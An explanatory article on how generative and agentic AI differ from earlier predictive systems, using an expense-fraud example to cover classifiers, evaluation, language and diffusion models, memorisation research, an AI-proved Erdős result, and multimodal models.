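# Generative and Agentic AI Across Modalities, and How They Differ from Earlier AI

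## What earlier AI systems produced and who acted on it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people use their intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Much of the AI that companies and governments used before the 2020s produced a small output, such as a label, score or forecast, and a person or a fixed program then decided what to do with it. Two newer kinds of AI have since come into wide use. Generative systems produce new text, images, sound, video or code, and agentic systems carry out chains of actions in software or with robots. Many current products do both.

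People made predictions from records long before computers existed. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine learning textbook by Hardt and Recht (2021), begins with a table of Breslau's population by age that the astronomer Edmond Halley drew up in 1693. It lists 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, which puts a forty-year-old's chance of dying within the year at about 2%. The English crown was then selling life annuities for fourteen times the yearly payout, which was too little for young buyers and too much for old ones. Halley used his table to work out how to price them by age. Hardt and Recht conclude from this example that a prediction becomes useful only once someone acts on it.

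### A classifier that scores expense claims

Some AI systems look for fraud in employees' expense claims. *Rosie the Robot* (Cuducos and Córdova, 2019) reports that the office that reimburses members of Congress in Brazil receives more than 20,000 claims a month. In 2016, a group of citizens started a project to check them with a program named Rosie. For each claim, Rosie calculates a probability that something is irregular.

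A model, in machine learning, is a function with adjustable numbers in it. One of the simplest for this job is logistic regression, which *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020) applies to insurance claims:

P(fraud) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x's are features of the claim and the b's are adjustable weights. In this invented example, x₁ is the amount as a multiple of the employee's usual claim, and x₂ is 1 if the receipt is missing and 0 if it is there. The weights are b₀ = −4, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 2. A claim for the usual amount with a receipt has z = −3 and a score of about 0.05. A claim for three times the usual amount without a receipt has z = 1 and a score of about 0.73.

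Training sets these weights automatically from data, here several years of past claims, each with its features and the label (fraudulent or honest) that an investigator gave it. Engineers choose a loss, which measures how bad a prediction is given the true label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a real fraud with a score of 0.73 gives a loss of 0.31, and one with a score of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over the training data. This procedure is called supervised learning because people supply the answers, and the task is classification when the answers come from a fixed, finite set of labels. The idea goes back at least to the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957. It read images of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 photosensors,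 sorted them into two classes, and corrected its weights whenever it got one wrong.

A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a model will work on new claims, because a flexible enough model can memorise every past claim and learn nothing about the next one. The *Generalization* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares this to a student who memorises the answers to old exams but can't answer a new question. Engineers therefore set aside some of the labelled claims before training, called the held-out test set, and test the finished model only on those.

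The test relies on the assumption that the held-out claims and all future claims come independently from the same distribution. If they do, the model's error rate on the held-out claims estimates its error rate on future claims, just as a poll estimates the views of a population. With 10,000 held-out claims and an observed error of 5%, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate becomes less reliable if the team repeatedly checks models against the test set and keeps whichever does best, because the choice then starts to fit the test set too. Teams usually address this by choosing between models on a third portion of the data, the validation set. In practice, the validation and test sets are not always kept separate. Dive into Deep Learning states that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies, because it uses no true test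 set.

Accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right, is the most familiar result of such a test but one of the least useful for fraud. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) analysed European card payments, about 0.2% of which were fraudulent. A model that labelled every payment legitimate would have been 99.8% accurate without catching any fraud. They prefer a measure based on the number of cases investigators have time to check. If investigators check 100 cards in a day and 40 are fraudulent, the precision is 0.4. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the highest possible precision was 0.5, so the researchers divide 0.4 by 0.5 to get a score of 0.8.

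Shared test sets later became the way the whole field measured progress. The first widely used ones appeared in the late 1980s. The best known was used in the ImageNet competition, held from 2010 to 2017, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes after training on about a million labelled examples. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best earlier score on a relevant benchmark as the field's main way of justifying a new method. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) sets out many complaints about this practice, including that researchers game the tests, that models exploit quirks of the data, and that good scores may not predict performance outside the test. But the basic procedure takes little effort and is hard to dispute wherever every test case has one recorded answer that a program can compare with the model's.

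### From the score to an effect

*ARMS* (2020) describes the usual arrangement in payment fraud detection. A model produces a score between 0 and 1, and a separate list of rules turns the score into one of three actions: accept the payment, raise an alert or decline the payment. One rule might accept everything below 0.5, and another might decline any payment above a certain amount. When two rules conflict, their priorities determine which one applies. Staff can switch off any rule.

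Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a card-fraud detection system with five layers, the fourth of which is a trained classifier. The payment terminal first checks the PIN and the balance. Hand-written rules then block obvious frauds, more hand-written rules assign risk scores to the remaining payments, and the classifier adds its own score. Finally, investigators telephone cardholders about the most suspicious payments and record what they learn. They can check only a few alerts a day, and if too many are false they may start to ignore the rest. The investigators write the rules and can change them whenever they want, but they cannot edit the classifier, which the bank can only retrain on new labels. LATINNO's *Operation "Love Serenade"* records that volunteers also review each suspicion raised by Rosie's scores before they file a complaint under Brazil's access-to-information law.

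Earlier AI systems could act without a person approving each case. A decline rule refuses a payment without human review, and the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* chapter notes that in some recent systems, a very high score bypasses the investigators and sends a text message directly to the cardholder. In these settings, the systems could take only a few actions, which someone had specified in advance.

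Acting on a model's predictions can also break the assumption behind held-out testing, that future data will resemble the test data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender starts granting loans on that basis, all applicants wear Oxfords, but they are no more likely to repay than before. Likewise, an employer that refuses all expense claims without receipts should expect to get more receipts, including some forged ones.

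Fraud systems also have a problem with their labels. Investigators mostly review payments that the model has already flagged as suspicious, so their verdicts don't come from a random sample. For the other payments, the bank waits, perhaps a month, and then labels any that customers haven't disputed as genuine. A fraud that the model didn't flag and the cardholder didn't notice therefore enters the next training set as a genuine payment. The held-out test still has some value, but it measures how well scores match the recorded labels, not whether using the scores does any good.

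Earlier kinds of AI are still in use. *CleverCatch* (2025) proposes a new model for detecting healthcare fraud, and classifiers remain the obvious tool for choosing which of a million records to examine. But the work around classifiers is changing. *FAA Framework* (2025) tries out large language models, which are generative models of text, on the investigator's tasks of planning an inquiry and collecting, plotting and analysing the data. One of its tests used the borderline cases in which a leading detection model was least confident.

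### The other kinds of earlier AI

Fraud classifiers are a convenient example of earlier AI, but not all earlier AI learned from data as they do. Expert systems, which had considerable success in industry, did not learn. They followed explicit rules based on specialists' knowledge and adapted poorly to anything new. A program that rejects any dinner above 60 euros unless the claim names a client is a very simple expert system.

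Planning systems work out a sequence of actions from a model of how each action changes the situation. Richard Bellman formulated one of the central methods, dynamic programming, in 1954. Hardt and Recht report that it is still used in supply chains and in landing SpaceX rockets, where the calculation's output controls the rocket's movement and no one approves the individual steps.

Recommenders rank existing films, products or advertisements for each user and make no new content. The ranking appears on the screen immediately and influences what the user clicks, and those clicks become the next training data. Hardt and Recht describe targeted advertising and content recommendation as the most successful commercial uses of machine learning up to 2021.

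Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and comes to favour the actions that were rewarded. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a version of this around 1959, and later systems used it to play Go and control dexterous robot hands. It can also teach a car to keep its lane, with a reward for every metre the car covers before the safety driver takes over. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) uses it to adjust a fraud system's alert threshold, which is normally a fixed rule.

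*Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes a progression from agents with hand-written rules to reinforcement-learning agents and then to agents built on language models. The dates don't fully fit this order, since Samuel's learning program came well before the boom in expert systems. According to the paper, rule-based agents were dependable in situations their designers had foreseen but often failed in others, while reinforcement-learning agents became very good at one task but needed a great deal of new data to learn the next.

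Some earlier systems also produced content. Machine translation produces sentences that may never have been written before, though the original text closely limits what they can say. Programs that predict the shape of a protein output the positions of thousands of atoms, which scientists can compare with a structure measured in the laboratory. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for this work. Earlier systems could therefore act, as rocket guidance, game players and recommenders did, or produce content, as translators did, but each did only one narrow job.

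### One expense claim, three systems

An employee returns from a two-day conference with a hotel invoice as a PDF, a photograph of a crumpled taxi receipt and an e-mail from the organisers. The company reimburses expenses only through a form on its web portal.

The scorer is the classifier described above, which takes the finished claim as a row of features and returns a number. The drafter is a generative model. The employee enters the trip's purpose and cost, and the model writes the claim, including a list of items and a paragraph of justification. The submitter is an agent, a system that takes several steps towards a goal. It reads the receipts, opens the portal, fills in the fields, answers the finance office's e-mail about the second hotel night and submits the claim.

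The scorer's number leads to one of three decisions: pay, review or refuse. The drafter instead builds text from tokens, units such as words or pieces of words. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible 200-token drafts, or about 10⁹⁴⁰. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but a huge number would make a good claim, so there is no single recorded answer to compare a draft with.

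The systems also differ in what happens to their output. A clerk or a rule acts on the score, and the employee reads, corrects and signs the draft. The submitter outputs commands that software executes as they arrive, so the claim may already be in the payment run by the time anyone reads it.

Finally, the systems differ in how many kinds of data, or modalities, they use. The scorer needs only a table of features and the drafter only text, but the submitter must handle photographs, page layouts, screens and e-mails, and produce clicks and keystrokes as well as words.

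The table describes the simplest form of each of the three systems, and variants may not show the same contrasts. An employer could have the scorer's output trigger a refusal letter without anyone approving it. The employer could also make the submitter stop before the last click and wait for the employee. A scorer could take photographs of receipts as input and still return one number.

| System | Output | Possible outputs | Who acts on it | What a mistake does |
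|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | A fraud score between 0 and 1 | One number, which a rule turns into pay, review or refuse | A clerk or a fixed rule | An honest claim waits, or a false one gets paid |
| Drafter | The text of a claim | About 10⁹⁴⁰ for 200 tokens | The employee, who edits and submits it | A wrong amount or an invented reason sits in the draft until the employee spots it, or signs it |
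| Submitter | A series of clicks, entries and e-mails | More with every step, depending on how the portal and the finance office respond | The system itself | A false claim is already on file, and someone has to find it and undo it |

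## How generative models produce new content

The expense scorer and the drafter could both learn from the same past claims, but they would learn different probabilities. Let x stand for the features of a claim and y for its label, honest or fraudulent. A discriminative model, such as logistic regression, estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label given the features. A generative model estimates p(x, y), the probability of each combination of features and label, or p(x) if the data have no labels. The MIT lecture notes *Discriminative vs Generative Classification* describe the generative task as potentially harder and more computationally demanding, but engineers can draw new examples from a trained generative model, which they can't do with p(y|x) alone.

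Suppose that 10% of past claims were fraudulent, and that receipts were missing from 60% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. To generate a claim, a program makes it fraudulent with probability 0.1, then leaves out the receipt with probability 0.6 if the claim is fraudulent or 0.1 if it is honest. The same numbers can be used to classify claims. Of all claims, 6% are fraudulent without a receipt and 9% are honest without one, so a claim without a receipt is fraudulent with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09) = 0.4. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where x is whether the receipt is missing and y is whether the claim is fraudulent. The rule turns any model of p(x, y) into a classifier. A model of p(y|x) alone can't generate claims, because it contains no information about how common missing receipts are.

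The counting gets harder with more features. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million possible combinations for each label, and a few years of claims are far too little data to estimate how often each one occurs. The naive Bayes method assumes that the features are independent given the label, so it needs only 20 frequencies per label. That assumption is usually false, so a claim drawn from the model might combine a hotel in Lyon with a taxi in Oslo.

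### Logistic regression against naive Bayes

*On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) challenged the view of most researchers at the time that modelling p(x, y) is wasted effort if the aim is only to classify. It compared logistic regression with naive Bayes. With yes-or-no features, both separate the classes with a weighted sum of the features and differ only in how they set the weights, so they are a natural pair to compare.

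With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, since it converges to the best classifier of this form. But the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of features, n. Ng and Jordan proved that for naive Bayes this number may grow only with log n. Naive Bayes estimates each of its parameters, which are frequencies, separately by counting, and the chance that an estimate is badly off falls exponentially as examples accumulate. Under the bound in the MIT notes, doubling the number of features takes only about 35 more examples of each label to keep every frequency within 0.1 of its true value. Accurate frequencies lead to accurate classifications only if few cases lie close to the boundary between the classes. Ng and Jordan showed that this holds under certain conditions, such as when most features carry information about the label and the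 independence assumption is true.

Ng and Jordan then ran both methods on 15 public datasets, averaging the error over 1,000 random splits into training and test data at each training-set size. Naive Bayes usually did better with few examples, and logistic regression usually caught up or overtook it as the number of examples grew. In a few datasets logistic regression never caught up. They thought this was mainly because there was too little data.

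Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and were less convinced. They found the two regimes in all eight datasets with continuous features but in only three of the seven with discrete features. They also objected that naive Bayes, unlike logistic regression, assumes independent features, so the comparison may be weak evidence about generative classifiers in general. When they used a generative model that allows correlated features, they found the two regimes in six of the eight continuous datasets.

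Their simulations, in which they knew the true distribution, gave the original claim less support. When the data fitted the generative model's assumptions, that model did best at every training-set size they tried. When the data were heavily skewed, logistic regression generally did better, and they found no convincing evidence that the generative classifier approached its own limit faster. They concluded that the choice depends on whether one trusts the model of p(x, y) or the model of p(y|x) more. This seems right, and it narrows Ng and Jordan's result without refuting it, since they had claimed only that two regimes can often occur. The pattern also appears in newer systems. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) applied both methods to features from pre-trained image networks and found that naive Bayes converged faster in every setting.

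### Writing one token at a time

A generator of text can't assume that its words are independent. Autoregressive models, which include most large language models, avoid the assumption with the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) · …

Here the x's are the tokens of a text in order. The rule is true of any distribution. If the first token of a three-token text has probability 0.6, the second has 0.5 given the first, and the third has 0.9 given both, the text has probability 0.27. An autoregressive model uses a single neural network for all of these factors. The network takes the text so far and computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

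pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Training uses the same negative-logarithm loss as the fraud scorer. For a whole text, engineers average it over the tokens and call the result the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/T) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂|x₁) + … + log p(x_T|x₁, …, x_(T−1))]

Nobody has to label the training text, because the right answer for each prediction is the next token in the text. A document of 1,000 tokens therefore supplies about 1,000 training examples.

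To generate text, a program runs the network on the user's prompt, draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end. Most programs let the user adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature, a number τ that divides every score before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling.

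Suppose the drafter has written "The last train had already" and the candidates for the next word are "left" with probability 0.6, "gone" with 0.3 and "departed" with 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the program squares these to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides by their sum, 0.46. The new probabilities are about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 2, they are about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, so less likely words come up more often. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks "left".

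Picking the most likely token at each step doesn't necessarily produce the most likely text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.4, so the pair has probability 0.24. If token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9, that pair is more likely, at 0.36, even though B is the less likely first token. The procedure also can't revise earlier tokens. If the model writes "Lisbon" for a conference that took place in Lyon, the wrong city becomes part of the input for every later token.

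### From noise to an image

Diffusion models take a different route and are best known for images. They learn to remove noise from examples, then start from pure noise and remove it in small steps. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, set out a standard version. An image is a list of numbers x₀, one for the brightness of each pixel in the simplest case, and the noising step mixes it with random noise ξ from a bell curve:

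x_t = e^(−t) · x₀ + √(1 − e^(−2t)) · ξ

The variable t sets the amount of noise. For a pixel with brightness 0.8 and a noise draw of 1, the result at t = 0.1 is 0.905 × 0.8 + 0.426 × 1 = 1.15, of which 0.72 comes from the original pixel. At t = 3 the result is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.04, of which only 0.04 comes from the original.

In training, a program picks an image, a noise level and a noise draw, and gives the network the noisy image x_t. The network outputs an estimate ξ̂ of the noise, and the loss is the squared error:

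loss = average of ‖ξ − ξ̂(x_t, t)‖²

If the true noise on a pixel is 1 and the estimate is 0.7, that pixel contributes a squared error of 0.09. The program added the noise, so the true value is already available, and diffusion models don't need human labels either.

The noise estimate also gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Mathematicians call this direction the score, s = −ξ̂ / √(1 − e^(−2t)). To make a new image, the program fills x with random noise at a large t and repeats the following update, where h is a small step and z is fresh noise:

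x ← x + h · (x + 2s) + √(2h) · z

After each update it lowers t by h, and it stops near t = 0. Removing all the noise at once would produce a blur, because a very noisy picture is compatible with many clean ones, and the best single estimate under a squared-error loss is their average. Small steps let the process settle on one picture. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, used 250 steps for small photographs. Some versions leave out the fresh noise, so the starting noise alone determines the result. To produce images that match a description, engineers give the network the description as an extra input during both training and sampling.

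An autoregressive model does not change a token after generating it, while a diffusion model revises its whole output at every step. Both methods work with several kinds of data. Engineers have built diffusion models that generate text, and autoregressive models can produce images and sound represented as tokens.

### Where classifiers and generators overlap

A language model's network has the form of a classifier. It takes the text so far as input and outputs a probability for each of perhaps 50,000 possible next tokens, which are its labels. For a single token, it estimates p(y|x) as the fraud scorer does. It generates text only because a program repeatedly draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives a distribution over whole texts.

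Without that loop, the model can serve as an ordinary classifier. An auditor can give it a claim, ask whether the claim is fraudulent, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token without generating anything. Random sampling alone doesn't make a program a generator in any interesting sense. A program could sample from the fraud scorer's output, calling a claim with a score of 0.73 fraudulent 73% of the time, but it would only ever produce one of two labels.

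Diffusion models can also classify images. Suppose a network has learned to remove noise from photographs, given a label for each one. To classify a new photograph, a program adds noise to it and has the network estimate that noise twice, first with the label "receipt" and then with the label "menu". The program repeats this with many noise samples and noise levels, then picks the label with the smaller average error. A smaller error means, roughly, that the photograph is more probable under that label. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule implies that this label is also the more probable one for the photograph. This method may need hundreds of network runs, while a dedicated classifier needs only one.

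The formulas are therefore a poor way to sort real systems. A translation program estimates the probability of a French text given an English one, which has the form p(y|x), but it still writes new sentences. In practice, it matters more whether the distribution covers a single label or a whole text or image, and whether a program samples from it.

The word "prediction" also causes confusion, because it has two meanings. When engineers say that a language model predicts the next token or that a diffusion model predicts the noise, they are describing the training objective, in which the network fills in something the program has hidden. The fraud scorer's 0.73 is a prediction in the everyday sense, a forecast about a particular case that an investigator can check. When the drafter writes "The last train had already left", the 0.6 for "left" reflects which words tend to follow in such texts,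 not how likely it is that the train had left. A language model can also produce forecasts, for example by writing that a claim has a 70% chance of being fraudulent, and people can check these like any other forecast. Some of the dispute over whether agents built on language models are "only predicting" comes from mixing up the two meanings.

### Copies of the training data

A sample from a generative model isn't necessarily new. Marion and Wu separate two properties that people often confuse. Novelty means that samples aren't copies of training data, and fidelity means that they are of good quality and follow the true distribution. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity, while one that copies its training examples has high fidelity but no novelty.

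Training a language model raises the probability of the exact words in its training texts, so some copying is expected. By the chain rule, the probability of reproducing a passage is the product of the probabilities the model gives each successive token, so reproducing a long passage reliably requires probabilities very close to 1. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 will reproduce a particular run of 50 tokens about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99, it will do so about 60% of the time.

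*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured such probabilities for passages from 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The researchers could extract little more than the copyright notice from some books, but the largest models had memorised others extensively. Models from Meta, Alibaba and Google had memorised some of the same passages, including models that otherwise memorised little. The researchers suggest that those models may have been trained on other sources that quote the passages, without being trained on the whole book.

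Commercial products' safeguards against this don't always work. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 for near-verbatim recall, which is roughly the share of a book that a model reproduces in long, almost exact blocks. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, recall was 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% with Grok 3. The researchers got these results without bypassing any safeguards, but they had to bypass them for the other two models. They used different settings for each model, so the figures aren't a ranking. The figures also come from one of the most widely copied novels in the world and from models released in the first half of 2025. They show that a commercial model can store most of a book, but not how often ordinary users receive copied text.

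Image generators also copy their training data. Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E reproduced a non-negligible portion of it.

### When diffusion models copy and when they don't

In theory, a diffusion model that reached the lowest possible loss on its training images would only copy them. Given a noisy picture, the model would in effect compare it with every training image, calculate which ones the picture probably came from, and estimate the noise accordingly. During generation, each step would move the picture closer to the training images until it matched one. Bonnaire and colleagues note that this happens unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, which it never does in practice.

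A large classifier can fit every training label exactly and still do well on new cases, but a diffusion model that fits its training data exactly can only copy its training images. Diffusion models therefore produce new images only because training stops short of the optimum. Marion and Wu sort the proposed explanations for why it stops short into three groups. The network may be too small for its dataset, its architecture may favour smooth or local solutions, or training may reach solutions that generalise well long before it reaches the one that copies the data.

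Bonnaire and colleagues tested the last idea on grey 32-by-32-pixel photographs of faces, with training sets of 128 to 32,768 images. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and counted as copies those whose distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of their distance to the second nearest. Picture quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copying started after roughly 300 steps for each image in the training set. With 1,000 images, the model therefore produces good pictures that aren't copies between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps. With 10,000 images, it does so until about 3 million steps. By the same arithmetic, with around 330 images, copying would start just as quality levels off.

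Larger training sets delay copying even when the network has processed each image equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps each image had come up the same number of times, whatever the size of the set. They attribute the delay to networks learning broad, smooth patterns first. These patterns are nearly the same for any sample of faces, while the sharp details that pick out individual training images take much longer to learn. Bigger networks went through both stages faster.

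Other researchers have found the same delay. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that memorisation starts later roughly in proportion to the size of the training set, in diffusion models of text as well as images. Marion and Wu trained models with 3 million to 201 million parameters on up to 16,384 small colour photographs. Larger datasets delayed copying and improved the best picture quality. Larger models started copying sooner but reached better quality before copying began.

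Marion and Wu also found that comparing results on training and test data, which reveals memorisation in a classifier, can miss it in a generative model. They measured how far the generated pictures, as a group, were from the training photographs and from held-out ones. The two distances stayed almost the same even as the model went from producing new pictures to producing copies. The training photographs are a good sample of the true distribution, so a set of copies looks like a good sample too. The model's loss on held-out images did reveal the copying, but it is a poor guide to picture quality.

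Researchers disagree about how much of this is settled. Marion and Wu consider the absence of copying in large systems largely explained, because engineers stop training long before the copying stage. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) says it is unresolved whether diffusion models truly generalise at all. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Marion and Wu also consider what a model learns before it starts to copy an open question. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) likewise says that researchers have not sufficiently explored how much the learned distribution depends on the particular training set across dataset and model sizes.

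The evidence for the delay is good, but much of it comes from small images and small training sets. Marion and Wu only conjecture that the delay explains why large systems seldom copy. This explanation also applies to the average image. A large system may reproduce a particular image because it appears many times in the training data, but the experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues weren't designed to test this.

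### New combinations and new results

A generative model can easily produce output that doesn't copy its training data. Ten thousand past claims can cover at most 1% of the roughly one million combinations of 20 yes-or-no features, so even naive Bayes will generate claims that no employee has ever filed. Nearly all of a modern generator's output is new in this sense, and most of it recombines familiar parts. Marion and Wu review a proposal that links this recombination to the design of image networks. Many of these networks apply the same weights across the whole picture and work mainly on small neighbourhoods, which would help a model combine details that never appeared in the same photograph.

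A stricter test is whether a generative model can produce something correct that nobody knew before. Mathematics suits this test because a program can check a proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. The research organisation Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that Epoch tested before its release, solved two, and the other four models solved none.

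One of the two, problem 126, concerns the sums of every pair in a set of n different positive whole numbers, and how many primes divide at least one of those sums. For example, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives the sums 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, whose prime factors are 2, 3, 5 and 7. Erdős and Paul Turán proved long ago that the number of primes grows at least in proportion to log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. Astra proved that it grows at least in proportion to √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, ignoring the constants in both results. The successful attempt took 16 hours and cost $247.

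Astra had to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Comparator, a program maintained by Lean's developers, confirmed that the proof was of exactly the right statement and used no unapproved assumptions. It then ran the proof through the kernel, the core of Lean that does the checking. People still have to make sure that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Most of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains, and Bloom reviewed the ones that Epoch had an AI system write. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that errors may remain in those.

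In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Astra is less likely to have copied the proof, since specialists have given most of Bloom's 68 problems a great deal of attention, and Adamczewski and Bloom report that no proof of any of them was known as of August 2026.

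The proof's originality is harder to judge. Astra solved problem 126 in all four of its attempts, including extra ones outside the official test, and Bloom's first impression is that these contain three distinct arguments, all elementary and reasonably short. He and Adamczewski caution that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of old ones. Recombining existing techniques can still matter a great deal. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem, and within days related techniques had solved other important problems. However, Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* notes that many AI solutions to Erdős problems have proved less original than they first appeared.

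Such results also depend on many attempts and a reliable check. Astra solved five of the 68 problems, two of them in only one try out of three. Epoch made 172 full attempts on 56 of the others without success, and the whole effort cost over $220,000. The number of solved problems has since risen quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, 2026, whether by humans or AI. Many of these solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month.

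## How one model handles text, images, sound and video

A modality is a kind of data with its own structure. Text is a sequence of symbols, a photograph is a grid of coloured pixels, a sound recording is a series of pressure measurements, and a video is a sequence of pictures. In the expense example, the submitter needs several modalities for a single claim.

People call an AI system multimodal for four reasons. It may accept several modalities, such as a photographed receipt and a typed question, but answer only in text. It may also produce several, such as a written reply with a diagram. It may use a single network for all of this, or it may combine specialist models behind one chat window, with a program that routes each request to the right model. The user may not notice the difference, but a routed system loses any information that its models don't pass to each other. If one model transcribes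 a spoken question and another answers the transcript, the second has no access to the speaker's tone of voice.

### Matching pictures with captions

An early way to connect images with language was to train a model to match them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet to train CLIP. They first trained a network to write each image's caption, but the exact words are hard to predict because one image can have many captions. A model that only predicted which words appeared, in any order, learned to recognise the ImageNet classes three times faster. Training a model to predict which caption belonged to which image made this learning another four times faster.

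CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and both embeddings have the same length. The similarity s between an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a batch of N matching pairs, the program computes all N × N similarities and treats the N captions as the possible labels for each image:

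loss for image i = −log [ e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) / (e^(sᵢ₁/τ) + … + e^(sᵢN/τ)) ]

It does the same for each caption, with the N images as labels, and averages the two losses. The temperature τ starts at 0.07, and training adjusts it along with the weights.

Suppose a batch contains two captioned photographs, one of a taxi receipt and one of a menu. The receipt photograph has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 with the menu's. Dividing by 0.07 gives 4.29 and 2.86. The softmax then gives the right caption a probability of 0.81, for a loss of 0.21. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with its own caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

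To classify photographs with CLIP, engineers embed the name or description of each class and pick the one whose embedding is closest to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training examples for the task. On ImageNet, CLIP matched ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. Engineers can change the labels by typing new ones, which they couldn't do with earlier classifiers. However, CLIP outputs only similarity scores, so it can choose from a list of captions but can't write one.

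### Adding an image encoder to a language model

In Flamingo (2022), DeepMind connected a pre-trained image network to a pre-trained language model. It left both unchanged and trained new layers that let the language model use information from the image as it generated text. LLaVA (2023) used a simpler connection, a trained matrix that converted the embeddings CLIP's image network computes for different parts of a picture to the same length as word embeddings. The language model then processed them like words in the prompt.

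These models can answer questions about a receipt but can't draw one. Their training loss covers only text tokens, and image embeddings don't come from a finite list that a program could sample from.

### Turning images, sound and video into tokens

Meta's Chameleon (2024) removed that limit by turning pictures into tokens. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A separate network, the image tokenizer, converts a 512-by-512-pixel picture into 1,024 tokens from a list of 8,192. Image and text tokens share a vocabulary of 65,536 entries. Meta trained Chameleon to predict the next token, using about 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. To make a picture, Chameleon generates 1,024 image tokens, and another network converts them into pixels (*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*, 2024).

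Since 8,192 is 2¹³, there are (2¹³)¹⁰²⁴ = 2^13,312 possible image sequences, or about 10^4,007, compared with about 10⁹⁴⁰ possibilities for the drafter's 200-token claim. But 2^13,312 is also an upper limit on how many different pictures the model can produce. An uncompressed picture of this size, with three bytes per pixel, takes up about 6.3 million bits, about 470 times as many as the 13,312 bits the tokens hold. The tokenizer therefore has to discard most of the fine detail. On average, one token covers a 16-by-16-pixel square, which on a photographed receipt might contain several digits of the total.

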